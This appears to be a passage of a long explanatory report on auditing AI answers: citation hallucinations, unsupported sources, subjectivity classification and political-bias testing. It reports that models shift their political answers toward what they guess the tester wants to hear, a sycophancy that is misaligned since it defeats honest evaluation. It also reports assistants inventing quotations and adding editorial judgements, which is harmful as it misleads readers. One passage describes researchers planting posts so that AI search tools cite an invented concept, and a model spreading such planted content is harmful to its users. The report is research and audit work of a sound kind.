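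In a larger study, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested only the links from ten models and research agents, which are systems that run many searches and write a long report. Between 5% and 18% of the links were dead. The researchers classed a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had a copy of the page, and as invented if it did not. Invented links made up 3–13% of all links. The archive is incomplete, so some "invented" pages may once have existed.

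Separating stale links from invented ones is useful because the two faults have different remedies. A stale link shows that the search index is out of date, whereas an invented one suggests that the model wrote an address without retrieving the page. For four OpenAI models, every dead link was classed as invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest rate of invented links, 13%, and also gave the most links, at 113 per question.

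Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A small model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

### Working links to pages without the claim

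Checking whether a page contains a claim takes much more work. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes SourceCheckup, which automates this check for medical answers. GPT-4 writes a question from a medical web page, and the model under test answers it and lists its sources. GPT-4 then splits the answer into statements and compares each statement with every source. This is more lenient than the rule Liu and colleagues use, because a statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, even one cited elsewhere. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, GPT-4 agreed with the majority verdict of three doctors 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time.

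The published version of *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. It reports that 50–90% of answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements and nearly half of answers lacked full support.

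GPT-4 with search had similar figures in the 2024 results. It averaged about six statements per answer, and 31% of them were unsupported. These failures were concentrated in certain answers, since 54% of answers were fully supported and only about 10% would have been if the failures had been spread at random. More than a fifth of answers had no sources. If those were of average length, they would account for about two thirds of the unsupported statements. Only 4% of the model's working links supported nothing in the answer, compared with 44–68% for models without search, so its main fault was leaving out citations.

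Newer models with search do cite sources, but their citations often fail on the details. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models a search tool and 130 research questions. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim. These are percentages for five of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
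|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99 | 96 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98 | 92 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 84 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 81 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 94 | 48 |

A reader who clicks a link and sees a relevant page could easily assume that the page contains the claim. Newer model versions did not always score higher in this test. Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59%, up from 52% for Sonnet 4.5.

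The last column may be too harsh. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues apply it to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may belong to only some of them. Their grader also fails any claim it is uncertain about. The gap between topic and support is probably too large for these rules to explain all of it.

The software around a model also affects its citations. Rao and colleagues found that 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead in their main test, whereas Onweller and colleagues could not open 1.1% of the same model's links. The two studies used different questions and search set-ups, so a failure rate can't be attributed to the model alone. Citations can differ even between one company's products. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports on a comparison of ChatGPT with OpenAI's API, which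 programmers use to access its models. The two agreed more often on which websites to cite than on the exact pages. Many audits use an API because it is easier to automate, so their results may not match what users see.

### Why more searching can make citations worse

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two models could use their tools. The cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims with a limit of two uses and 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, support fell from 80% to 58%. Almost all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Support probably fell because a model that has many pages to combine more often cites the wrong page for a fact.

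Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors through three freely available research systems. In each, several agents divide the work. Some agents search and summarise, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person. They checked each agent's sentences only against the material that the agent had received, which shows where an error began. They sorted the errors into four types:

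- The sentence contains something that is not in the agent's material.
- The sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- The material had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- The agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all.

Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of their sentences, while an agent in Nvidia's AI-Q system that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator. Roughly 31% of the orchestrator's errors were invented content, and the rest were citation mistakes. A reader of such a report can't tell whether the system made up an unsupported sentence or lost its source.

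The study covered only 20 questions per system, and the automated method matched human verdicts on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. Still, two changes based on the diagnosis raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points: telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and giving it extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes.

### Correct answers with unsupported citations

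AI answers can become more accurate while their citations support them less often, as happened with Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The company Oumi collected Overviews in late 2025 and again in early 2026, after Google had switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Search Engine Land reported that the test used the SimpleQA questions. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether each answer was correct and its own model to judge whether the linked pages supported each sentence. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that a reader could not verify from the links also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google responded that the study has "serious holes".

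Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that about one claim in nine lacked support in the cited sources. This more recent figure is much lower than Oumi's 56%, but the two don't contradict each other, because Oumi's counts whole answers rather than claims. If each claim independently has an 8/9 chance of being supported, an answer with seven claims has a 44% chance of being fully supported ((8/9)^7 ≈ 0.44). The other 56% of such answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. The exact match is a coincidence, since the two studies used different questions and graders.

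### Whether citations make an answer verifiable

Citations let readers check an answer for themselves and make outside audits of its sources possible. Liu and colleagues argue that readers can then decide whether to trust a statement without anyone having to rule on its truth. But *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found in mid-2025 that 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no websites.

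Paywalls seem to be a limited obstacle. In the 2024 medical audit, only 3–7% of working links led to sites with paywalls. Access may be worse in specialist subjects. On questions from 32 academic and professional fields, 7–17% of the links that Rao and colleagues tested led to sites that blocked their automated requests, mostly academic publishers. The team checked those pages in a real browser and found that almost all of them existed, although some may have required a subscription. Model graders may also mark a claim as unsupported because they could not read a blocked page.

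A bigger weakness is that few readers check the citations. Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers* reports that people click through from AI search and chatbots much less often than from Google Search. They may trust the citations anyway, since Zhang and colleagues point to earlier research in which the number and type of citations strongly influenced users, even when the citations were wrong.

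Checking also takes time and knowledge. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, notes that users may lack access to databases or the expertise to judge a study. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research agents link each key claim to specific evidence, show where sources contradict one another and keep the effort of checking low. A link to the relevant sentence would help a reader who now has to search a 40-page report for one number.

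Checking whether a cited page supports an answer would not help if the page has no evidence behind it. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers invented a concept and posted about it on websites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week. Most of the researchers' attempts on other topics failed, but where the method worked, an answer that repeated the posts accurately could have had perfect citation recall and precision.

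People also create such pages without intending to deceive an AI system. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, used AI summaries to write his newsletter and attributed invented quotations to real people. Columbia Journalism Review reports that 15 of his 53 posts contained them. A model that cited one of those posts for a quotation would pass a citation check, because the words are on the page. The journalist Menno van den Bos discovered the problem by looking for the quotations in the publication they supposedly came from, a check that citation recall and precision don't include.

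## Subjectivity: telling opinion from fact

An answer can cite its sources accurately and still mislead, for example by repeating a politician's opinion, quoted on the cited page, as fact. A citation check may well pass the answer because the words appear on the page. To catch this error, a grader first has to recognise the opinion, and people disagree about what counts as one often enough that researchers have written rules for deciding.

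### A definition that annotators can apply

One set of rules comes from CheckThat!, a recurring competition in which research teams test their systems on the same data. In its subjectivity task, a system reads a single sentence from a news article and labels it subjective or objective. The official page, CheckThat! Lab's *Task 1*, refers competitors to the rules that Antici, Galassi and colleagues published in *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (2023). A sentence is subjective if personal feelings, tastes or opinions shape its content. Annotators, the people who label the data, look for any of five signs:

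- an explicit opinion of the author's, including speculation that leads to a conclusion
- sarcasm or irony
- a personal wish or appeal
- discriminatory or belittling language
- a figure of speech that conveys the author's opinion

All other sentences are objective. The label applies only to the writer's own views, so a sentence that reports someone else's opinion is objective, and so is a direct quotation, however heated. Conclusions that rest on facts are also objective.

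An objective sentence, in this sense, can be false or unfair. In the bus example, "Ridership rose 12%" is objective even though the report gives 8%. "The drivers' union called the cut a reckless gamble" is an attributed opinion, and it is objective whether or not the union used those words. A writer could quote only the union for a whole page without writing a subjective sentence. Antici and colleagues sort sentences into objective ones, from which a reader can extract information directly, and subjective ones, which need further processing. Heil and Bang (2025), in *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025*, describe that processing as removing emotion, opinion and interpretation so that a fact-checking system can work on what is left.

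Under one surprising rule, "I am angry about the fare cut" is objective, because the writer is the best authority on their own feelings. Antici and colleagues note that an influential 1999 study by Janyce Wiebe and others treated such sentences as subjective. Two careful teams can therefore give the same sentence opposite labels without either being wrong, so a subjectivity score means little without the labeling rules used to produce it.

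### Hard cases

Suppose an answer says that ridership rose "only 5%". A reader can check the figure, but "only" adds that it is lower than someone hoped, and none of the five signs clearly covers that. In *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025) told their models that intensifiers, such as "so" in "so damaged", can indicate subjectivity, and "only" has a similar effect. It helps to ask what the figure falls short of. If the answer doesn't say, "only" just expresses the writer's disappointment, whereas a reader can check a comparison such as "only 5%, half of what the department forecast".

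"Terrorist" looks like belittling language, so a sentence that calls a group terrorists in passing is probably subjective. "The United States lists the group as a terrorist organisation" reports a fact that can be checked against the list. Annotators don't always treat charged words as subjective. Elbouanani and colleagues found an Arabic sentence in the 2025 data that calls one side "the enemy" and is labelled "objective", although the dataset's criteria say that politically charged language is subjective.

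"Dictator" is harder because it has more factual content. Two people could agree on everything a leader has done to courts, newspapers and elections and still disagree about whether the word fits, partly because they set different thresholds and partly because the word also expresses condemnation. In the EBU study, four assistants answered the question "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and 40% of the answers had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

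Researchers who work on the same data disagree about whether forecasts are subjective. Heil and Bang present one of the English sentences, "The trend is expected to reverse as soon as next month", as a typical objective sentence, while Elbouanani and colleagues instructed their models to label predictions subjective. The sentence is hard to label partly because "is expected" doesn't say who expects the reversal. "The central bank expects the trend to reverse" would be much easier to label because it attributes the opinion.

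A quoted insult, by contrast, is easy to classify under the rules. If a minister calls a rival a liar, the sentence reporting it is objective because the insult is the minister's. But the rule depends on the quotation being real. Of the 1,053 answers in the EBU study that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. In one answer, Gemini reported that Orbán "is described as" Putin's bridgehead in the EU, in quotation marks, with a link to a page that doesn't contain the phrase. The evaluators thought the quotation was invented, but a sentence classifier would have to label the sentence objective.

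In *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025*, Sahitaj, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 20 English sentences on which annotators had disagreed. Some relied on irony, such as "What could possibly go wrong?", which contains no opinion word. Others attached a hostile phrase to a factual accusation, as in "bribed by a globalist billionaire". Evidence could show whether someone paid a bribe, but not whether "globalist" fairly describes the payer, and the rules allow only one label for the whole sentence.

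### Words that describe and judge at once

"Cruel" is harder to classify as opinion or fact, because calling a jailer cruel both describes how he treats prisoners and condemns him for it. Philosophers call such ideas thick concepts, a term Bernard Williams popularized in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). They contrast them with thin concepts such as "bad", which evaluate but describe little.

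Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that "cruel" can't be split into a factual part, such as "he deliberately makes prisoners suffer", and an evaluative part, "that is wrong". Surgeons before anaesthesia knowingly caused terrible pain but weren't cruel, and someone can be cruel without causing any obvious pain. No neutral description picks out the same acts, because a speaker has to understand the moral outlook behind the word to know which new cases it covers. If Putnam is right, removing the opinion from "the jailer was cruel" doesn't leave a fact for the fact-checker. Deleting the word isn't neutral either, because a historian who calls a ruler exceptionally cruel is giving the reader information.

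"Reckless" in the bus example is another such word. The department's files might show that officials ignored a warning about lost revenue. That would be evidence that the cut was reckless, but people could still disagree about how much risk a city should take with its buses.

In practice, a measure can work without a clean split between fact and value, as long as people who apply the same rules give the same labels often enough for the purpose at hand. Antici and colleagues tested this with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In a first trial on 270 sentences, seven annotators scored 0.40. The team then discussed the disputed cases, rewrote the rules, and labelled 1,049 sentences from 23 articles on political affairs. Annotators were paired, and scored 0.51 when they labelled independently. After each pair discussed its ambiguous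 sentences, the score rose to 0.83, and a third person had to decide only 89 sentences.

The 0.83 shows only that two people can usually agree on a label after discussion, and a different pair might have agreed on a different label. For a grader who works alone, 0.51 is the relevant figure. Of the 89 sentences that went to a third person, 70 ended up with the label "subjective". A third person was therefore needed for 17% of all the subjective sentences, but only 3% of the objective ones. The rules work well for recognising plain reporting and much less well for recognising opinion, which is the fault that a tester wants to find.

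In a second trial, on 70 sentences, annotators who could see the whole article agreed with each other less (0.38) than those who saw only the sentence (0.53). The team suspected that clearly opinionated neighbouring sentences made people more willing to call a doubtful one subjective. It therefore had annotators label isolated sentences for the final corpus, which improved agreement but withheld information that an ordinary reader would have.

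A tester comparing two models over thousands of sentences can tolerate a lot of disagreement, provided the doubtful cases affect both models equally. But such disputed judgments would be a poor basis for telling a writer that one particular sentence is opinion.

### Training a classifier

A subjectivity classifier is a program that applies these labels automatically. Early ones relied on word lists or simple statistical methods. Lists of loaded words do badly. When Antici and colleagues tried a word-list tool called TextBlob, its agreement with their annotators was −0.21, worse than chance. Most research teams later switched to encoders, which are small language models that convert a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Developers fine-tune an encoder by showing it labelled sentences repeatedly and adjusting it whenever its prediction differs from the label. The 2025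 competition supplied 830 English sentences for this, 298 of them subjective. Developers can also skip the training and give a large general model the rules in a prompt.

The competition scores systems by macro F1. For each label, precision is the share of sentences given that label that were labelled correctly, and recall is the share of sentences that should have that label that the system labelled correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, as in the claim-checking scores. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "objective" and "subjective", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one.

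In Heil and Bang's tests, an encoder called ModernBERT had an F1 score of 0.84 on objective sentences and 0.00 on subjective ones, for a macro F1 of 0.42. A program that called every sentence objective would get the same scores on a test where about 72% of sentences are objective. Its accuracy would be about 72%, so accuracy alone can hide a failure to identify any subjective sentences. The encoder that Heil and Bang entered scored 0.80 on objective sentences and 0.57 on subjective ones, for a macro F1 of 0.68, and came 16th of 24.

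Elbouanani and colleagues list the winning scores alongside those of a simple baseline system:

| Language | Best macro F1 | Baseline | Training data in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.85 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Romanian | 0.81 | 0.65 | No |
| Italian | 0.81 | 0.69 | Yes |
| English | 0.81 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Polish | 0.69 | 0.57 | No |
| Arabic | 0.69 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.63 | No |
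| Greek | 0.51 | 0.42 | No |

A low score in this table may reflect poor labels as much as a poor classifier. Arabic had the largest training set, and Romanian, which had none, did as well as English, so a lack of training data doesn't explain the pattern. Elbouanani and colleagues, who won the Arabic contest, blame the labels in the Arabic data. None of their early attempts on the 2025 data scored above 0.55, yet a similar method scored 0.84 on the Arabic data from 2023. Translating the sentences into English barely helped, but when an Arabic-speaking member of the team relabelled a small sample, the score rose to 0.65. One apparent mistake was a plain announcement of a television broadcast of the World Cup opening, which had been labelled subjective. Sahitaj and colleagues found that a German classifier got worse when they added translated Arabic sentences to its training data, although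 they changed a training setting at the same time.

Elbouanani and colleagues first asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini whether each of 484 English sentences was subjective. Macro F1 was 0.54, and only 32% of the sentences that the model called subjective had been labelled that way by the annotators. Adding the annotation rules raised macro F1 to 0.66, and adding six labelled examples raised it to 0.76. More elaborate methods gained little; having two copies of the model argue opposite sides and a third decide scored 0.77. So the model initially applied a much broader definition of subjectivity than the annotators did, and most of the improvement came from giving it the definition used in this test. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and current ones may well need fewer hints, but even a stronger model needs to be told which convention a tester has adopted about forecasts or feelings.

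### Learning neutrality from Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia offers many more examples, because its editors have spent years removing opinion from articles under its "neutral point of view" policy. Pryzant and colleagues, in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2020), collected edits that cited this policy and paired each original sentence with its corrected version, producing about 180,000 pairs. In one pair, an editor changed "exposé" to "statements" in a sentence about nutrition studies. "Exposé" presupposes that the work revealed something true that others had hidden, and "statements" does not.

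The pairs can train a system to rewrite sentences as well as detect faults. Pryzant and colleagues built two versions. One marks the words likely to be a problem and then edits them, which lets a person inspect or overrule its choices. The other rewrites the sentence in one step.

Such a system learns the habits of Wikipedia's editors, which don't match the CheckThat! rules. For example, one editor changed "the deepest game in the world", said of the board game Go, to "one of the deepest games". The new wording is more modest, but it is still an evaluation that no evidence could settle. The data also records only the sentences that someone fixed. An unedited sentence may be neutral, or it may be in an article that few editors read. And since each pair covers only one sentence, a system can't learn from it to recognize when an article leaves out one side of a dispute.

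Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested whether general language models could apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy given in a prompt. The models identified biased edits with 64% accuracy on a set in which half were biased, so guessing would give 50%. Some models flagged too many edits and others too few. They did better at rewriting biased sentences, removing 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also made many changes that the editors had not, including grammatical ones unrelated to neutrality.

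If the editors are the reference standard, those extra changes are errors. But members of the public judged the models' rewrites more neutral than the editors' about 70% of the time. Either the models applied the policy more thoroughly than busy volunteers do, or people mistake a smooth, bland style for neutrality, and the ratings alone can't show which. Each extra change may also alter the meaning or add something the source doesn't support, so a developer who uses a model to tone down answers would have to check the facts again afterwards. The models in this study are now two years old, so the 64% is a poor guide to current ones, but the conflict between the editors' standard and the public's doesn't depend on how good the model is.

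### What changes when the text is an AI answer

Developers trained these tools on sentences written by journalists and volunteer editors. Assistants' answers differ from such text, and the differences can cause the tools to label opinion as fact or fact as opinion.

Answers often separate an opinion from its attribution. In the EBU study, Gemini answered the question about Orbán with a list of points "often raised in the debate", one of which referred to a "slave law" on overtime. A classifier given only that item would treat the loaded phrase as the writer's own, but might not flag it if the introduction were included. The broadcaster's evaluators saw the whole answer and still objected, because the phrase had no named source and readers might take it for the broadcaster's.

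AI answers sometimes drop the cues that mark a statement as opinion or satire in its source. When asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity drew on a satirical Radio France column and stated that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostile reactions. The column's readers knew this was a joke, but Perplexity restated it as an ordinary factual sentence, with no irony for a classifier to detect, so only someone who opened the source could see the problem.

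The rule about feelings doesn't carry over to AI answers either. Antici and colleagues don't count "I am angry" as subjective, because a journalist knows whether he or she is angry. If a model writes that it finds a policy troubling, nobody can rely on that as testimony in the same way, and readers will mainly take it as a judgment of the policy.

False alarms also make up a larger share of flags when opinion is rarer. In the tests by Elbouanani and colleagues, a quarter of the 484 sentences were subjective. GPT-4o mini with six examples found 60% of them, and 69% of the sentences it flagged were subjective. This implies it wrongly flagged about 9% of the objective sentences. Suppose only one in 20 sentences in an assistant's answers is subjective. Out of 1,000 sentences, the same classifier would correctly flag 30 and wrongly flag about 86, so roughly three quarters of its flags would be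 wrong. A tester who reported the raw number of flags would greatly overstate how opinionated the assistant is.

### Journalists' ratings of whole answers

The EBU and the BBC avoided these problems, at considerable expense, by having journalists read whole answers along with their sources. Their study, published in October 2025, involved 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Each broadcaster put the same 30 core questions, translated where necessary, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's sources where possible. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Is climate change getting better?" Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their websites but lifted the blocks for the test.

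In all, 271 journalists rated the 2,709 answers to the core questions without knowing which assistant had written them. They applied five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims
- whether the answer makes clear what is opinion and what is fact
- editorialising, but only where the answer draws on the broadcaster's own content
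- context, meaning whether a non-expert would get enough information and enough of the relevant perspectives

For each criterion, a journalist could find no issues, some issues or significant issues, or answer "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Each broadcaster's project team then checked every rating of "significant issues".

Most of the 45% of answers with a significant issue had a problem with sourcing, and only 6% of all answers presented opinion as fact. Editorialising also came to 6%, or 141 answers, but out of only the 2,221 that used or claimed to use the broadcaster's content. The assistants differed much more on some criteria than on others. These are percentages of answers with significant issues:

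| Assistant | Any | Sourcing | Context | Opinion as fact | Editorialising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 13 | 6 | 11 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 23 | 6 | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 7 |

Gemini's sourcing raises the overall figure, which would be about 34% without it. Copilot gave the shortest answers, which probably explains its trouble with context. The four assistants presented opinion as fact at nearly the same rate.

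The 6% also leaves out 474 answers in which journalists found milder problems of the same kind. With those included, about a quarter of all answers blurred opinion and fact to some degree. The journalists couldn't tell whether another 123 answers did.

The clearest example is Copilot's answer about NATO, which repeated the politician Alexandr Vondra's praise of the alliance as fact. The evaluator at Czech Radio called the text "highly misleading". Starting the sentence with "Alexandr Vondra says that" would have fixed it.

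Other answers in this category have little to do with taste or feeling. Copilot told Radio-Canada that the United States was imposing tariffs equal to those of its trading partners, a White House claim that several economists had refuted. Whether two tariffs are equal is a factual question, so under the CheckThat! rules the sentence would be objective and probably false. The journalists classed it as opinion because Copilot repeated one party's disputed claim without attributing it. Their category is wider than subjectivity, so the 6% isn't comparable with the share of subjective sentences that a classifier finds.

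Assistants also credited opinions to the wrong people. Copilot credited an analysis by the German broadcaster ZDF with the claim that climate change had made forest fires near Los Angeles more likely, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with the view that the AI revolution wouldn't have happened without Nvidia, but this was a quotation from a financial economist. These answers look careful because they attribute the opinion, but they make a news organisation appear to take sides.

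Editorialising, by contrast, adds a judgement that isn't in the source. Perplexity wrote that Donald Trump had calculated tariffs with "his own, politically motivated formula" and cited two ZDF pages, neither of which describes the formula that way. ChatGPT called the method "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Such additions often came at the end of an answer, where ChatGPT in particular tended to sum up. Its answer for Radio France drew almost entirely on that broadcaster until the end, where it said, without a citation, that the tariffs rested on "exaggerated figures".

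Some of these ratings are debatable. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected when ChatGPT wrote of "positive steps in the fight against climate change", arguing that a measure one person finds positive may strike another as inadequate or harmful. Many careful readers would accept that wording. Differences in how strictly broadcasters rated answers may help explain why the share with significant editorialising ranged from 2% at one broadcaster to 15% at another, and the share with opinion presented as fact from 1% to 17%. But each broadcaster rated its own set of answers, mostly in its own language, so the variation could equally come from the assistants. The study gives both explanations and warns against ranking countries or languages by these figures.

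The broadcasters also had a stake in the result. They were judging how technology companies used their work, and the EBU has used the findings to press regulators for action. Broadcasters are well placed to notice when an assistant misquotes them. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism towards one company, but not a shared tendency among the broadcasters to judge all four assistants harshly.

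The wording of the prompts may also have caused some of the faults. Gemini often wrote phrases such as "according to CBC News" without linking to any CBC content, and the authors suspect it was responding to the request to use the broadcaster's sources. Another assistant treated a Georgian broadcaster's silence about an event as a denial. Ordinary users who don't ask for a particular broadcaster's sources would probably see fewer of these false attributions, and perhaps less editorialising in a broadcaster's name.

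The free products of mid-2025 are now out of date, and significant problems in separating opinion from fact were already becoming less common. In the BBC's sample of answers, the share with such problems fell to 3%, from 12% in an earlier round that the BBC ran on its own in December 2024. The samples were small (237 answers, and 362 in the earlier round), and the earlier round used paid or business versions of three of the assistants, so the change isn't purely due to improvement in the models.

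Repeating the study is slow, since journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. The EBU said in its press release for the results, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to continue the study on a rolling basis. No later international round seems to have taken place. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered the EBU's July 2026 call for stronger AI rules, still relied on the October 2025 figures. According to the same article, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey were by then using chatbots for news, up from the 7% that the EBU had quoted the year before.

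## Bias: slant in what is said, left out or refused

An answer can attribute every opinion correctly and still lean towards one side. Calling it slanted implies a baseline, the answer an unbiased model would have given. For example, the answer about the bus fare cut mentioned the drivers' union but not the passenger groups. It leans against the cut when compared with the transport department's report, which covers both, but not when compared with a month of local newspapers that quoted only the union.

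No baseline for measuring bias satisfies everyone. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) calls true neutrality impossible and offers eight ways to approximate it. Testers still have to choose a baseline because they need a number, partly because a US procurement rule now calls for such tests from AI suppliers. Questionnaires use the midpoint of a political scale, rubrics use a written description of a good answer, paired prompts use equal treatment of two opposing requests, and reader surveys use whatever looks fair to people in both parties.

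How biased a model appears can depend on the test. OpenAI's GPT-5 leaned left on a questionnaire, scored low for bias on OpenAI's own rubric, and treated opposing requests alike 89% of the time in a test by Anthropic, a competitor.

### Questionnaires and the midpoint of a scale

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each one, the respondent chooses "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on two scales, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers who give the quiz to a model usually treat the model's distance from the centre as its bias. But the position of the centre depends on which propositions the quiz's makers chose and how they weighted them.

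Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had given models the Political Compass quiz. Ten of them used prompts that pushed the model to pick one of the four options. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, even the most compliant of their ten models failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time, and four models never picked one. In 95 of the 100 invalid answers the researchers read, the model wrote that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. A person who responded like that would seem neutral or undecided, but the quiz has no option for either.

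The wording of the question also changed the results. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. The social shift was larger than the gap the quiz's website had put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

Röttger and colleagues also asked two models, GPT-3.5 and one from the French company Mistral, for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on each of the 62 propositions. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in its own prose. The Mistral model did the same on 23. No proposition changed the other way, so the format itself may have pushed the models towards agreeing. On economic questions, at least two thirds of the changes were from a left-wing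 answer to a right-wing one, so the quiz had made both models look more left-wing than their writing did.

Some researchers still use the quiz. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that it at least gets the direction of a model's lean right, because models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings. But other questionnaires often force a choice too, so agreement between them doesn't show that a model's free answers lean the same way.

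A later experiment suggests that the scores also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the Political Compass and 1,540 Pew Research Center survey questions that real Americans had answered. They compared each model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans by measuring how far, on average, answers would have to move along the scale for the two sets to match. For example, if a model always picks the second of four ordered answers and Democrats split 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% across the four, the distance is 0.8 of a step. If Republicans split 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, their distance is 1.1 steps, so the question counts as closer to Democrats even though the model's answer was moderate.

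All six models leaned left on the quiz, and on the 500 most partisan survey questions they were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time. That share fell to 14–43% when Törnberg and Schimmel added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Replacing "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat" raised it only to 85–93%. The researchers also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear, without saying who the user was, and 75% of the time the models chose the one that Democrats prefer. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a model's score partly reflects its guess about the tester's politics.

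This is good evidence that the score isn't a fixed property of the model, but the reason for the shift is less clear. A model might misread the added sentence as a request to answer as a conservative Republican. Models that start on the left also have more room to move right. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of what someone wants to hear may not describe the process that produced its answer.

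In ordinary use, the user's politics seem to matter much less. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five US states, just before the midterm elections of November 2026. A browser extension sent each political question four times from the users' own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the question is repeated, the second answer in each setting showed how much variation to expect by chance. Two AI models rated the slant of every answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican).

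Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by about a tenth of a standard deviation, or a little under 0.1 points on that scale. The difference seems to come from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone hardly changed. A few answers changed a lot. One Michigan Democrat, who cared most about protecting democracy, received an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. But the graders found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

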